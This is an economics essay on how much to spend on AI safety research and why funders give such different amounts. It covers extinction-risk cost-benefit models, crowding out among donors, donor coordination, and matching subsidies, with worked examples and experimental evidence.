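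But the survey only weakly supports a budget of that size. Lashkari lists several biases that could affect the answers, including question wording and people's tendency to give moderate probabilities to very unlikely events. The slides also quote Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who objected that many of the questions start from the viewpoint of people worried about extinction.

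The rough figure of 1.8 percent needs the same change, because it corresponds to about $1,000 per person over the whole decade. That is $100 per person a year, or $34 billion a year for 340 million Americans, which is still about 20 times the traceable outside funding. The figure stays above zero because the elasticity is fixed at 0.01, which makes the very first dollars extremely productive. Jones's risk formula has no such early gains. Because the field now spends so little, it matters a great deal which assumption is closer to the truth.

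The August slides repeat the figures from the March 2025 draft. The abstract of Jones's published chapter keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most cases. The numbers better support a more modest claim in the slides, that $100 billion a year (a third of a percent of GDP) is easy to justify.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would build it. In their model, AI that takes over economic decisions can raise growth from 1.75 percent a year to perhaps 30 percent, but it may also cause extinction. They calculate the extinction risk at which the planner would be indifferent between building this AI and not building it.

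The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The parameter θ measures this: the higher it is, the less a rich society gains from becoming richer still. With 30 percent growth and a discount rate of 3 percent, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is:

- 45 percent if θ is 1 (logarithmic utility)
- 0.28 percent if θ is 1.5, the value they consider realistic
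- about 0.001 percent if θ is 2

Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028 percent, but their table shows a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent.

These very low figures also depend on the level of consumption at which utility is set to zero. Growiec and Prettner use a subsistence level, and their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. For someone that far above subsistence, further growth adds almost no utility. If today's consumption were 100 times subsistence, the acceptable risk for θ = 1.5 would rise from 0.28 percent to about 6 percent.

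The same formulas give the most that the planner would pay to eliminate a risk. With logarithmic utility, eliminating a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction is worth about 19 percent of consumption in every later year. With the lowest growth rate and highest discount rate that Growiec and Prettner consider, it's still worth 11 percent. For θ = 1.5 the figure is over 99 percent, but this reflects the utility scale more than what any society would accept.

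Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety. Their model supports paying a high price for safety, but it can't show how much to spend because it doesn't include how spending affects risk. If safety research achieved nothing, the planner in their model could avoid the risk only by doing without the AI.

Besides speeding up growth, AI could help people live longer. Jones's August slides summarise an earlier model in which AI also halves death rates by curing diseases such as cancer. Even quite cautious people would then accept a 25 percent risk, because they are weighing the risk of dying from AI against the risk of dying from disease. The prospect of longer lives makes people more willing to build AI, but it also raises the value of surviving and therefore what they should pay to make AI safe.

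### Concern for other people

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks, without appealing to the distant future. They also warn that the argument from future generations implies that the present generation should accept extreme sacrifices for even a small reduction in risk, and a democratic government cannot base its policy on that. Modest concern for others avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give it.

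One extension of Jones's model uses existing spending on foreign aid to estimate how much people care about strangers. In the model, people divide their income between their own consumption, aid that saves particular lives now, and AI safety, which would protect about 8 billion strangers. Including this concern for strangers raises the rough figure from 1.8 percent of GDP to about 4 percent. Spreading that sum over ten years brings it to about 0.4 percent a year.

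Aid budgets are an imperfect guide to generosity because governments also give aid for diplomatic and commercial reasons. The extension therefore counts only aid meant to save lives. But it focuses on programmes that survived recent cuts, which probably makes voters look more generous than they are. Its main appeal is that governments would only have to be consistent with what they already do.

One objection to spending $10 million to save a life from AI is that some charities save one for about $5,000. Part of the answer is that the $10 million is what Americans will pay for their own safety, while the $5,000 is what it costs to protect someone in a poor country. A government deciding whether taxpayers should consume less in order to be safer can reasonably use the first number. But a donor with a fixed charitable budget should compare costs, so for that donor the objection is a serious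 one.

Jones's baseline implies that, if only Americans count, the first dollars spent on AI safety research prevent an expected death for about $25 million, well above the $10 million at which American agencies value a statistical life. If all 8 billion people count, the cost falls to about $1 million. This is the public-good problem, since research that costs too much for one country to justify may be worth funding for the world as a whole. Comparing the $1 million with the American $10 million overstates the global case, however, because the average value of a statistical life is lower worldwide, where people with lower incomes can pay less.

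A million dollars per life saved is still 200 times what the best charities need. To match them, $100 million of safety research would have to lower the risk of extinction by 2.5 in a million. Donors who think that research at today's small scale achieves this, or who care about future generations, can still prefer AI safety. Jones's baseline alone does not justify that choice for donors who count only people alive today.

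### Asteroids and the national share of the benefit

In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly, but doubts that the usual value of life shows what countries are willing to pay to prevent extinction. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and a government that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. But a country that prevents an AI catastrophe can't limit the benefit to its own citizens.

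Chevalier looks at asteroid defence, which has the same feature. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90 percent of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but provided little money at first. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier generously estimates that the whole effort cost $3 billion.

Without any defence, the yearly chance of a collision that would destroy all or much of the United States is about 2.4 in a million. Chevalier guesses that NASA's work has halved this. If so, the work prevents about 4,100 expected American deaths over ten years, at roughly $0.75 million for each death prevented. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million.

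With a life value that low, Jones's baseline gives zero spending even without counting the extra years of cost. But a low cost per life saved doesn't prove that people put a low value on protection. A country might fund every useful project available at $0.75 million per life saved, then stop because the next one would cost far more. Chevalier assumes constant returns (each further dollar achieves as much as the last) and acknowledges that diminishing returns would raise the implied value of a life.

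Benefits to foreigners can't explain the low American figure either, since the calculation counts only American lives. Chevalier suggests instead that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or may find very small probabilities hard to judge. The second explanation seems more likely, because the public supports asteroid defence. In a 2023 survey, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not do it. Judging whether a government spends enough is even harder for AI, because experts disagree about the risk.

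Free riding is clearer in the international figures. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, which is roughly in line with Europe's lower estimates of the value of life. Other countries spend almost nothing. For AI, Chevalier expects some countries to rely on research that others pay for. If the United States slowed its AI development, other countries might even take more risk to gain an economic advantage.

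The asteroid case is therefore better evidence of how much governments will spend than of how much they should. Public goods theory predicts spending below the efficient level. As Chevalier notes, Jones does not say who would do the spending, and governments have shown far less will than these sums require. But Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

### The unmeasured effect of spending

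The effect of money on risk is the weakest number in all these calculations, because Jones has no data on it. The baseline assumes that spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. The random draws spread this share evenly between 0 and 99 percent, which is also a guess. The ten million draws show how the answer changes with the assumptions, but not which assumptions are right.

Another model rests on a far more optimistic guess about how much safety spending reduces risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* measures that spending by the value of the services that an AI company's customers give up. Over 18 months of rapid progress, diverting compute worth 11.5 percent of those services to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent. Giving up this share of one company's services therefore reduces the risk by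 a larger proportion than spending a full year of American GDP does in Jones's baseline. The paper describes its numbers as a scenario built on judgements about risk.

In that model, unlike in Jones's, safety knowledge gained early lowers every later risk, so most of the effort should come near the start. Jones's model has a single period, so a dollar spent in the first year achieves as much as one spent in the ninth.

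Some safety research may also make AI systems more capable. The compute model includes this possibility, and in it, committing in advance to a fixed share of compute for safety has little downside unless the research does increase capabilities. Jones's formula omits this effect, although it could cause extra spending to raise the risk. Increasing spending very rapidly could also waste money. Coefficient Giving already finds it harder to recruit people than to fund them, and spending $34 billion a year would require far more researchers than the field has.

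Lashkari asks whether a single best guess is the right basis for a decision. Someone who dislikes unknown odds might plan for the worst plausible probability, which would usually mean spending more. People will also learn more about the risk as AI develops, and can adjust spending accordingly. That favours starting with research useful across a wide range of risks, and makes spending a fixed share of GDP for ten years look too rigid.

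A break-even point is more useful than a share of GDP for deciding whether to spend the next billion dollars. At $10 million a life, $1 billion has to prevent 100 expected deaths to break even. If only Americans count, it must lower the risk of extinction by about 3 in 10 million. Jones's baseline implies a reduction of about 1.2 in 10 million, so research would need to be only two and a half times as effective as Jones assumes. Nobody can yet measure the effect of safety research with anything close to this precision.

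## Why do self-interested and altruistic funders give such different amounts?

In Jones's baseline, a country of entirely selfish people would agree to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI. Any one of them deciding alone would spend nothing, because almost all of the benefit goes to other people. An altruistic funder gives some weight to that benefit, and even a small weight can justify a large gift, especially from someone rich.

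### One person in Jones's model

Spending is worthwhile in Jones's model only if its effectiveness times what people would pay to remove the risk exceeds 1. This product is 4.2 in the baseline, but Jones's simpler approximation of 3 is close enough here.

If one person among N pays, their dollar lowers the risk as much as anyone else's, but they receive only 1/N of the benefit. The product becomes 3/N, which is below 1 in any group of more than three people, and the United States has about 340 million. Jones doesn't work out this case or the ones below, but they follow from the same equations.

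The same reasoning applies to countries. Britain has about a fifth of the population of the United States. If Britons had American incomes and valued their lives as highly as Americans do, Britain's product would be 0.6, so a selfish Britain acting alone would spend nothing.

An altruistic funder also counts the benefit to strangers. Suppose nobody else gives, and a funder with average income weighs a stranger's life at w times their own. The product is then

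(3/N) × [1 + w(N − 1)], which is about 3w when N is large

This funder gives something only if w is more than about 1/3.

The threshold is far lower for a rich funder, because Jones assumes that the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption. An extra dollar is worth a ten-thousandth as much to someone who consumes 100 times the average, so the threshold falls to about 1/30,000. With logarithmic utility, it would fall only to about 1/300.

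Jones's condition compares ten years of benefit with one year of cost, and counting all ten years of cost makes each threshold ten times higher. Counting all 8 billion people, and not only Americans, makes it about 24 times lower. The table gives the lowest weight on a stranger's life at which a funder starts to give:

| Funder's consumption | Who counts | One year of cost | Ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
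| Average | Americans | 1/3 | 3.3 |
| Average | Everyone | 1/70 | 1/7 |
| 100 times the average | Americans | 1/30,000 | 1/3,000 |
| 100 times the average | Everyone | 1/700,000 | 1/70,000 |

A threshold of 3.3 means that even someone who values every other American's life as highly as their own would give nothing. Someone who consumes 100 times the average, or about $5.6 million a year, would give if they cared about strangers even slightly. This is consistent with a few very rich people providing most of the outside money for AI safety research. The model doesn't explain why most other rich people give nothing to it.

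Under the same assumptions, and with all ten years of cost counted, a wholly selfish person would also start to give once they consumed about $1.9 billion a year. Hardly anyone consumes that much, so selfish concern for one's own survival probably doesn't explain the large gifts. The model leaves out companies' commercial reasons to pay for safety.

### When funders respond to each other

These thresholds assume that nobody else gives. In practice, funders can often see or guess what others will give, and may change their own gifts in response.

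Suppose two funders each have an income of 105 and the same utility function as the ten funders in the earlier example, ln(consumption) + 0.1 ln(research). Each gives 5 and consumes 100, so research receives 10. If 3 of income then moves from the first funder to the second, the first cuts its gift to 2 and the second raises its gift to 8. Both still consume 100, and research still receives 10.

This is the neutrality result. The economist Peter Warr proved it in 1983, and Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian extended it in *On the private provision of public goods*. It holds because the funders care only about their own consumption and the total amount of research. After the transfer they can still have the same amounts of both, so they choose them again.

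The result holds only while the same people keep giving. If the transfer is 10, the first funder has 95 left and stops giving, while the second has 115 and gives 10.45. Concentrating money with one funder can therefore raise total giving slightly.

Taxing the funders to pay for research doesn't change total research funding either, as long as the tax is no more than 5 each. If the government takes 2 from each funder and spends the 4 on research, each funder cuts its gift from 5 to 3. Research still receives 10, so the tax crowds out private gifts one for one. Once the tax exceeds 5 each, the funders have no gifts left to cut, and every further dollar of tax adds a dollar to research. A tax of 9.55 each would bring research funding to 19.1, the efficient level for these two funders.

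Total funding rises slightly more if the government raises the money from people who were not giving. If it raises 2 from them, the two funders each cut their gifts by 0.95, so the total rises by only about 0.10. The funders treat the new research almost like extra income, so they give less and spend what they save on themselves.

This depends heavily on how quickly the returns to research diminish. If we replace 0.1 ln(research) with 0.01 × research, each further dollar of research is worth as much as the last. The two funders still give 10 together before any outside gift, but each consumes 100 whatever anyone else gives, so an outside gift of 2 raises the total by the full 2. A tax on the givers themselves still crowds out their gifts one for one.

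Jones's risk formula is close to this second case at today's scale. Under it, spending $1.6 billion lowers the value of the next dollar by less than 0.01 percent, so one altruist would have almost no reason to give less because another gave more. In the short run, returns probably diminish much faster, because the field has too few people to do or judge the work. A new funder might therefore displace more giving by other donors than the formula implies.

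*Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality also fails if givers consider how their gifts change the relative prices of private goods. Barbieri and Malueg find that when contributors have private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one.

### Warm glow

In *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, Bernheim (1986) extended the neutrality results, whose central assumption is that people care about their own gift only because it changes the total. He concluded that this assumption has "untenable implications". In the late 1980s Andreoni developed an alternative in which people also get what economists call a warm glow, or enjoyment from the act of giving.

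If funders get a "warm glow" from the act of giving, government spending only partly crowds out their gifts. Taxes can pay for the research that a gift would have bought, but they don't replace the pleasure of giving. Suppose the two funders also get 0.05 ln(own gift) of utility from giving. With incomes of 105, each now gives about 9.5, and research receives 19.1 in total. If the government takes 2 from each and spends the 4 on research, each funder cuts its gift by only about 1. Total research funding rises to 21.1, an increase equal to half of the tax money.

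Donors have other motives too. *Are charities in competition?* describes some who value the effect of their own donation without considering how it changes what other donors do. The economist Nageeb Ali told GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities, that people may also give partly to show others that they are altruistic (*A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016*).

The funders most devoted to reducing AI risk may be the easiest to crowd out of a particular project, although they may well spend the money on another safety project. A foundation whose staff care only about results should be the quickest to withdraw when someone else pays for a project, because the result no longer depends on its money. A donor who wants the satisfaction of giving or the credit for it has more reason to continue.

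### How much crowding out do charities experience?

The best detailed evidence comes from American social charities. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) studied tax returns from 1985 to 2002 for 8,062 charities working in areas such as housing, food, employment and community improvement. On average, each charity received about $787,000 a year in private donations and $905,000 in government grants, and spent $91,000 on fundraising.

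Simply comparing grants and donations would be misleading, because an event like a hurricane can increase both at once and make it look as if grants attract donations. Many earlier studies found crowding out close to zero, and some found that grants attracted gifts. In an earlier study, Payne used changes in government transfers to people in each state to isolate changes in grants that weren't caused by events that also affect donations, and the estimate of crowding out rose from zero to about 50 percent. The 2011 study takes a similar approach to both grants and fundraising, and compares each charity with itself over time.

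It finds that a $1,000 government grant reduces private donations by $727, mainly because the charity spends $137 less on fundraising, which costs it $772 in donations. Donors respond to the grant itself by giving about $45 more. The charity still gains $410, which is the $273 left from the grant after the lost donations plus the $137 saved on fundraising.

The split of crowding out between donors and fundraising is less certain than the total. Donors' direct response accounts for between slightly below zero and 30 percent of the crowding out, depending on which kinds of organisation Andreoni and Payne include. They also dropped 27,630 of the original 41,442 charities because these never reported any grants, any donations or any fundraising. That was reasonable for studying changes in fundraising, but it means the $727 figure may not apply to charities that rely on a few large gifts.

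Donors to AI safety organisations can often read about a large grant, such as one of $160 million, as soon as the recipient announces it, while donors to a local food bank may not know that it has received a government grant. AI safety donors are therefore more likely to give less in response. The organisation may also do less fundraising, since several years of money gives it less reason to look for new donors. If so, a funder could reduce crowding out by asking grantees to keep raising money elsewhere, which is similar to a condition Andreoni and Payne suggest for government grants.

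A generous funder could also encourage others to give. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea in *Who Saves us From Risk?*, using a laboratory game in which players invested in a common pool and took turns dividing it. In the last round of the first session, groups with a player who took less than an equal share after a loss invested about twice as much as groups in which everyone usually took more. But replacing one player in each group made no difference to how much the remaining players invested in each other. In a second experiment, people assigned to play with one simulated altruist did invest more in later rounds than those assigned to play with none. This is weak evidence about foundations, whose gifts are much larger and whose staff often know each other.

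### Differences in belief and concern

Altruists can also give very different amounts because they disagree about the risk. Take a funder with average income who counts everyone in the world and all ten years of cost. If they believe the risk is 1 percent, they give if they value a stranger's life at more than 1/7 of their own. If they believe it is 10 percent, the threshold falls to 1/70. If they believe it is 0.1 percent, they give nothing even if they value a stranger's life as much as their own.

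Concern for future people works in the same way. Adding one future generation as large as the present population triples the benefit in Jones's model and lowers the threshold from 1/7 to 1/21. Philosophers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill emphasise that trillions of people may live in the future. A funder who gives full weight to one trillion of them counts about 250 times as much benefit as a funder who counts only people alive today, whereas raising the risk from 1 percent to 5 percent multiplies the benefit by only five.

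Modest differences in concern can produce much larger differences in giving. Suppose the two funders without a warm glow from the earlier example each have an income of 105, but the second puts twice as much weight on research (0.2 instead of 0.1). The second then gives 17.5 and the first gives nothing, because the first would give only if research funding were below 10.5, and the second already provides more than that. An observer might conclude that the first funder doesn't care about AI safety, even though it cares half as much as the second.

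The total then depends on the most worried funder, who may be the best informed or the most mistaken. Funders who think research has gone too far can't reduce the total, because the least they can give is zero.

Funders also disagree about which research to support. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes quite different priorities:

- Macroscopic Ventures concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced systems.
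- Jaan Tallinn's priorities include restrictions on AI, such as speed limits and off-switches.
- Schmidt Sciences focuses on academic research, and its wider AI programme also supports work that makes AI more capable.

When funders with different priorities support the same field, one funder's gift can end up paying for another's preferred projects. Suppose a large foundation has $70 million and wants 60 percent of all spending to go to testing AI systems and 40 percent to controlling them. As the only funder, it would give $42 million to testing and $28 million to control. Then a smaller foundation that prefers control gives its entire $30 million to that work. The large foundation responds by moving $18 million from control to testing. The totals are now $60 million for testing and $40 million for control, which is the split the large foundation wanted.

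The smaller foundation gave $30 million to control, but total funding for control rose by only $12 million, and the other $18 million in effect went to testing. Funding for safety research as a whole still rose by $30 million, because both foundations had fixed budgets for it. So crowding out can be severe for one line of research even when it doesn't reduce funding for the field. A small donor with unusual priorities should therefore look for work that the largest funder would not support at all.

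*Models with Two or More Public Goods* (Cornes and Itaya, 2004) shows that voluntary giving to many public goods typically produces the wrong mix of them as well as too little in total. For AI safety, more total funding could still leave important areas underfunded if the main funders overlook similar areas.

### Patience

Two altruists who agree about the risk and the research can still disagree about when to spend. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, models two funders, one more patient than the other, who pay for the same public good from fixed budgets. They can invest whatever they have not yet spent.

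In the simplest outcome, the impatient funder pays for everything at first and the patient funder pays for everything afterwards. The patient funder sees that spending is already higher today than it would like, so it saves its money for later. The impatient funder knows that the patient funder will pay later, so it spends even faster, which leaves it better off and the patient funder worse off.

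Suppose each funder has $100 million and utility is logarithmic. The impatient funder discounts future benefits at 20 percent a year and the patient one at 5 percent. Alone, the impatient funder would start by spending $20 million a year. If both had to commit to their plans simultaneously, the impatient funder would start at $25 million a year and run out after about eight years. In Trammell's main outcome, where they can watch each other and revise their plans, the impatient funder starts at about $31 million a year and runs out after a little over five years. Total spending then falls by about half, because the patient funder starts at a much lower rate.

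Even a slight difference in patience is enough to produce this division. Trammell finds many other possible outcomes, including efficient ones in which each funder cooperates because the other would otherwise retaliate. But only the divided outcome also appears when the game has a fixed end date and that date is set further and further in the future.

Donors differ in patience. Trammell cites a survey of people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with its resources. Of the 377 who answered a question about time, 44 percent did not value a benefit less for coming later, while 10 percent discounted the future by at least 5 percent a year.

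The model also applies to laws that would force charitable funds to spend a minimum share each year. Donor-advised funds, accounts in which Americans set money aside for later giving, held almost $150 billion by 2020, and critics accuse their holders of withholding it. Trammell replies that saving can be reasonable when others spend hastily. For a very patient funder who controls only a tiny share of a cause's money, a spending minimum can be almost as bad as losing the whole budget.

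That conclusion doesn't apply well to AI safety. In Trammell's model, the benefit at each moment depends on what funders spend then, whereas safety research builds on earlier results and may be useless if it arrives after a catastrophe. Believing that there is a 20 percent chance each year that it will soon be too late has roughly the same effect as a 20 percent discount rate. A donor who cares equally about every generation may therefore be in a great hurry. When AI safety donors seem to differ in patience, they may often differ in when they expect dangerous systems to arrive.

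Some donors also hurry to give because they expect much larger sums to arrive later, and *We need unhobbled donors* urges individuals to start neglected projects before then. This resembles the division in Trammell's model, with today's small donors giving first and people with newer fortunes giving later.

### Do donors hold back because a large foundation will pay?

Nobody appears to have measured whether donors give less to AI safety because they expect Coefficient Giving to pay. The problem is best documented in global health, where GiveWell advised both the public and Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna fund Coefficient Giving.

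GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, from 2014, describes two donors who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap but would rather the other did. Each therefore has a reason to hide their plans and wait. Good Ventures announced its grants before most people gave, so that gifts from individuals would affect how much each charity received. Those gifts would have had no effect if GiveWell had asked Good Ventures to wait until the end of the year and then fill whatever gaps remained.

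GiveWell soon faced a real case when a donor revealed a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell wanted SCI to raise $6.3 million in total, while the donor thought SCI could use as much as $8.3 million. If GiveWell had taken full account of the gift, it would have recommended $1 million less from others, and SCI would still have raised $6.3 million. If the donor had kept the plan private, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell and the donor agreed on a target of $6.8 million, so the $1 million gift added about $500,000 to what SCI was expected to raise.

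Ali told GiveWell that if Good Ventures filled the remaining funding gaps, he expected small donors to realise eventually that their donations made no difference. This might take a couple of years, and some donors might then move to less effective charities. Benjamin Ross Hoffman's *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism, part 5* quotes a similar worry from GiveWell, that a reputation for filling every gap would encourage other donors to avoid the causes it liked best.

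GiveWell's remedy in 2015 was "splitting", where the large funder pays a fixed share of each gap and leaves the rest to others. A small donor's dollar then adds a full dollar that year. But *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that the unfilled part of a gap may carry over to the next year. ("Funging" means that a large donor gives less when a small one gives more.) If the large funder pays half of whatever remains each year, a dollar given today reduces its payment by 50 cents next year and another 25 cents the year after, so in the long run the small donor has mostly saved the large one money.

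In AI safety, however, one funder's donation can allow another to give more, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees don't want any single source to provide most of their money, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give about one more dollar. This applies especially to groups that work on policy, whose influence depends partly on who funds them, so it may be less common in technical research.

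Coefficient Giving also says that the projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal projects that Good Ventures supports. Good Ventures has chosen not to fund some of the recommended projects, so a donor who waits for it to fund them may wait indefinitely. Coefficient Giving made this estimate itself and has an interest in attracting other donors. But it advises more than 20 individuals who give significant amounts to the field, so at least some donors continue to give despite Coefficient Giving's size.

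Relying on the largest funder is also risky because it is short of staff. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could look for projects themselves, although it would have liked to do both. A good project may therefore go unfunded even when the foundation has plenty of money. Small donors have the most reason to give to projects that are too new or too small for its staff to examine.

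Donors can also try to estimate crowding out for each project before they give. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* forecast how likely each of 18 AI safety proposals seeking money in July 2026 was to succeed if the reader gave nothing, part of what it needed, or the full amount. The forecast for no gift takes into account that other donors could fund the project. If a project would probably succeed without the gift, the donor's money can do more elsewhere.

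## Do matching subsidies raise the total?

A matching subsidy is a payment by a third party that adds a fixed amount to each dollar a funder gives. In theory, a large enough match can raise voluntary funding to the efficient level. In experiments with real donors, a match tends to raise people's own gifts by perhaps 10 to 20 percent, so most of the increase in the total is the match money. Whether a match adds to funding for AI safety research therefore depends mainly on where the match money would otherwise have gone.

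### The price of giving

The price of giving is what a funder pays for one more dollar of research. If a third party adds m dollars to each dollar given, a gift of one dollar brings 1 + m dollars of research, so the price is

p = 1/(1 + m)

A one-to-one match lowers the price from 1 to 0.50. A three-to-one match, meaning three match dollars for each dollar given, lowers it to 0.25.

Tax relief also lowers the price of giving. If the government refunds a share r of each gift, the price is 1 − r, so a 50 percent refund lowers it as much as a one-to-one match. A donor who gets both a refund and a match at rate m pays (1 − r)/(1 + m) per dollar of research. With a one-to-one match and a 25 percent refund, a dollar of research costs the donor 37.5 cents.

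### The ten funders with a match

In the earlier example, ten funders with incomes of 100 gave 9.9 in total when each decided separately, while the efficient level was 90.9. Suppose the government now adds nine dollars to each dollar they give and pays for this with a flat tax T on each funder. Each funder takes the tax and the other gifts as fixed. Giving one more dollar costs 1/(100 − T − g) in utility from consumption. It brings ten dollars of research, which are worth 10 × 0.1/G. The funder stops where these are equal:

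1/(100 − T − g) = 1/G, so G = 100 − T − g

Ten equal gifts of g and the match buy 100g of research, and the tax must cover nine times each gift, so T = 9g. Substituting yields 100g = 100 − 10g, so each funder gives 0.909. The match adds 81.8, which brings the total to the efficient level of 90.9.

The same steps give the result for other match rates:

| Match | Price of giving | Each funder gives | Match adds | Total research |
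|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 28.8 | 38.5 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| 19 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 158.3 | 166.7 |

A match can be too generous. At 19 to 1, the funders buy almost twice the efficient amount of research, because each pays only a twentieth of the cost but receives a tenth of the benefit.

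The funders' own gifts fall slightly because the tax leaves them poorer. Tax revenue funds nearly all the extra research. A government that can tax each funder 8.18 to pay for a match could instead tax each one 9.09 and buy the efficient amount of research directly. The main reason to prefer a match is that the funders choose the projects, which helps if they know more about the research than officials do.

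The calculation assumes that each funder takes the tax as given. But each dollar a funder gives adds nine dollars to the match bill, and the funder pays a tenth of that bill in tax. For a funder who accounts for this, ten dollars of research cost $1.90, so the price per dollar of research is 0.19 instead of 0.10. If all ten funders account for it, each gives only 0.50 and research reaches 50, a little over half the efficient level.

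A larger group doesn't solve this problem. With a thousand funders, the right match is 999 to 1 and each funder pays a thousandth of its cost in tax, so giving a dollar still adds almost a dollar to the giver's own tax. The price of giving is again nearly twice what it should be, and research reaches about 52 percent of the efficient level.

The problem is solved if each funder's tax equals the sum of the other nine funders' gifts. Each dollar given still attracts nine more, one from each of the other funders, but giving more no longer raises the giver's own tax. Each dollar of total funding then costs the giver exactly $0.10, even if the giver anticipates the tax. In effect, each funder has promised to match everyone else's gifts one to one, so the scheme works only if nobody can withdraw from it.

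### Funders who benefit unequally

The nine-to-one match works because each of the ten funders receives exactly a tenth of the benefit. In 1919 the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed a more general rule, in which each person pays a share of the cost, called a Lindahl price, equal to their own marginal benefit. At the efficient level, these prices add up to the whole cost, and everyone wants the same amount of the public good at the price they face.

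Suppose five of the funders put a weight of 0.15 on research and the other five a weight of 0.05. If they all pay Lindahl prices, research comes to 89.0. Each funder's price equals what the next dollar of research is worth to them, which is 14.7 cents for the first five and 5.3 cents for the others. These prices correspond to matches of 5.8 to 1 and 17.7 to 1, so the funders who benefit less get the larger match.

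A single nine-to-one match does badly here. It is too generous for the keener five, so they push research up to about 129. The other five then stop giving but still pay the tax.

To set the right matching rates, the government has to know how much each funder benefits. Funders have a reason to understate this, because a smaller stated benefit brings a larger match, and many may not know it themselves. For AI safety, the benefit depends on the size of the risk, which experts disagree about. Lindahl prices would give the largest matches to people who think the risk is negligible, or say they do.

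### Altruistic funders

An altruistic funder already counts part of what other people gain, and so needs a smaller match. Take n identical funders, each of whom values a dollar of benefit to someone else at w dollars. At the efficient level, a dollar of research is worth 1/n to the funder and 1/n to each of the others. The funder therefore counts it as worth [1 + w(n − 1)]/n. The match should bring the price down to that figure and no further:

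m = n/[1 + w(n − 1)] − 1

With ten funders, the right match is 9 to 1 if w is zero, about 4.3 to 1 if w is 0.1, and 0.8 to 1 if w is 0.5. A funder who values other people's benefits as much as their own (w = 1) needs no match. If all ten funders had these values and still received a one-to-one match, they would buy 167 of research, unless they also counted what the match costs taxpayers.

For a very large group, the formula comes close to 1/w − 1. A funder who gives strangers' benefits a tenth of the weight of their own therefore needs a match of only about 9 to 1, however many people benefit. One who gives them half the weight needs a one-to-one match. But a wholly selfish funder who shares the benefit with 8 billion people would need about 8 billion to 1, which nobody could pay for. Matching is therefore realistic mainly for funders who are already fairly altruistic. However, the matcher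 can't observe altruism any better than it can observe benefits, and an altruist who wants a larger match can pretend to be selfish.

### How donors respond in practice

In *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving*, Karlan and List (2007) tested different match rates on 50,083 past donors to an American civil-liberties organisation. In August 2005 the organisation sent them all a four-page fundraising letter. A third of the letters included no match offer. In the rest, a fellow member offered to add one, two or three dollars to each dollar given, with the rate chosen at random.

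| Match offered | Share who gave | Own gifts per letter | Including the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | $0.81 | $0.81 |
| 1 to 1 | 2.1% | $0.94 | $1.87 |
| 2 to 1 | 2.3% | $1.03 | $3.08 |
| 3 to 1 | 2.3% | $0.94 | $3.75 |

Across the three match rates, offering a match raised donors' own gifts by 19 percent, or about 15 cents per letter. This increase is slightly less than twice its standard error, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The larger matches raised no more from donors than the one-to-one match.

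The experiment doesn't show whether donors ignore the price. The ten funders in the example calculate exactly, and they also give about the same amount at every match rate. Donors who simply like to give their usual $45 would do the same.

The larger match rates were poor value for a matcher who wants to draw in other people's money. Each match dollar brought in about 13 cents in extra gifts at one to one and about 4 cents at three to one.

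The result also may not carry over to AI safety. Almost the whole effect came from states that voted for George W. Bush in 2004, where donors' own gifts per letter rose by 55 percent. The match worked better on people who had previously given less than $35 than on larger donors. Karlan and List left out anyone who had given over $1,000, and much of the money for AI safety comes from donors who give far more than that.

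The letters that mentioned a match also carried another piece of news, namely that somebody else was willing to put a lot of money into the cause. Huck and Rasul (2010), in *Matched Fundraising*, separated the two effects. In June 2006 the Bavarian State Opera in Munich wrote to people who had bought tickets in the past year, asking for money for children's music workshops. Huck and Rasul compared four versions of the letter, which went to 14,000 people at random. These are the average gifts among people who gave:

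- €74.30 when the letter mentioned no other donor
- €132 when it said that a donor would give €60,000 outright
- €101 when it said that the same donor would add 50 cents to each euro, up to €60,000
- €92.30 when the donor would add a full euro

Announcing the large gift without using it as a match worked best. With a match, the workshops received more for each gift (€185 at one to one, counting the match), but donors gave less of their own money. A donor who wanted the workshops to receive €132 would need to give only €66 under a one-to-one match. A donor who cared only about their own gift would still give €132. The average gift was between these two amounts.

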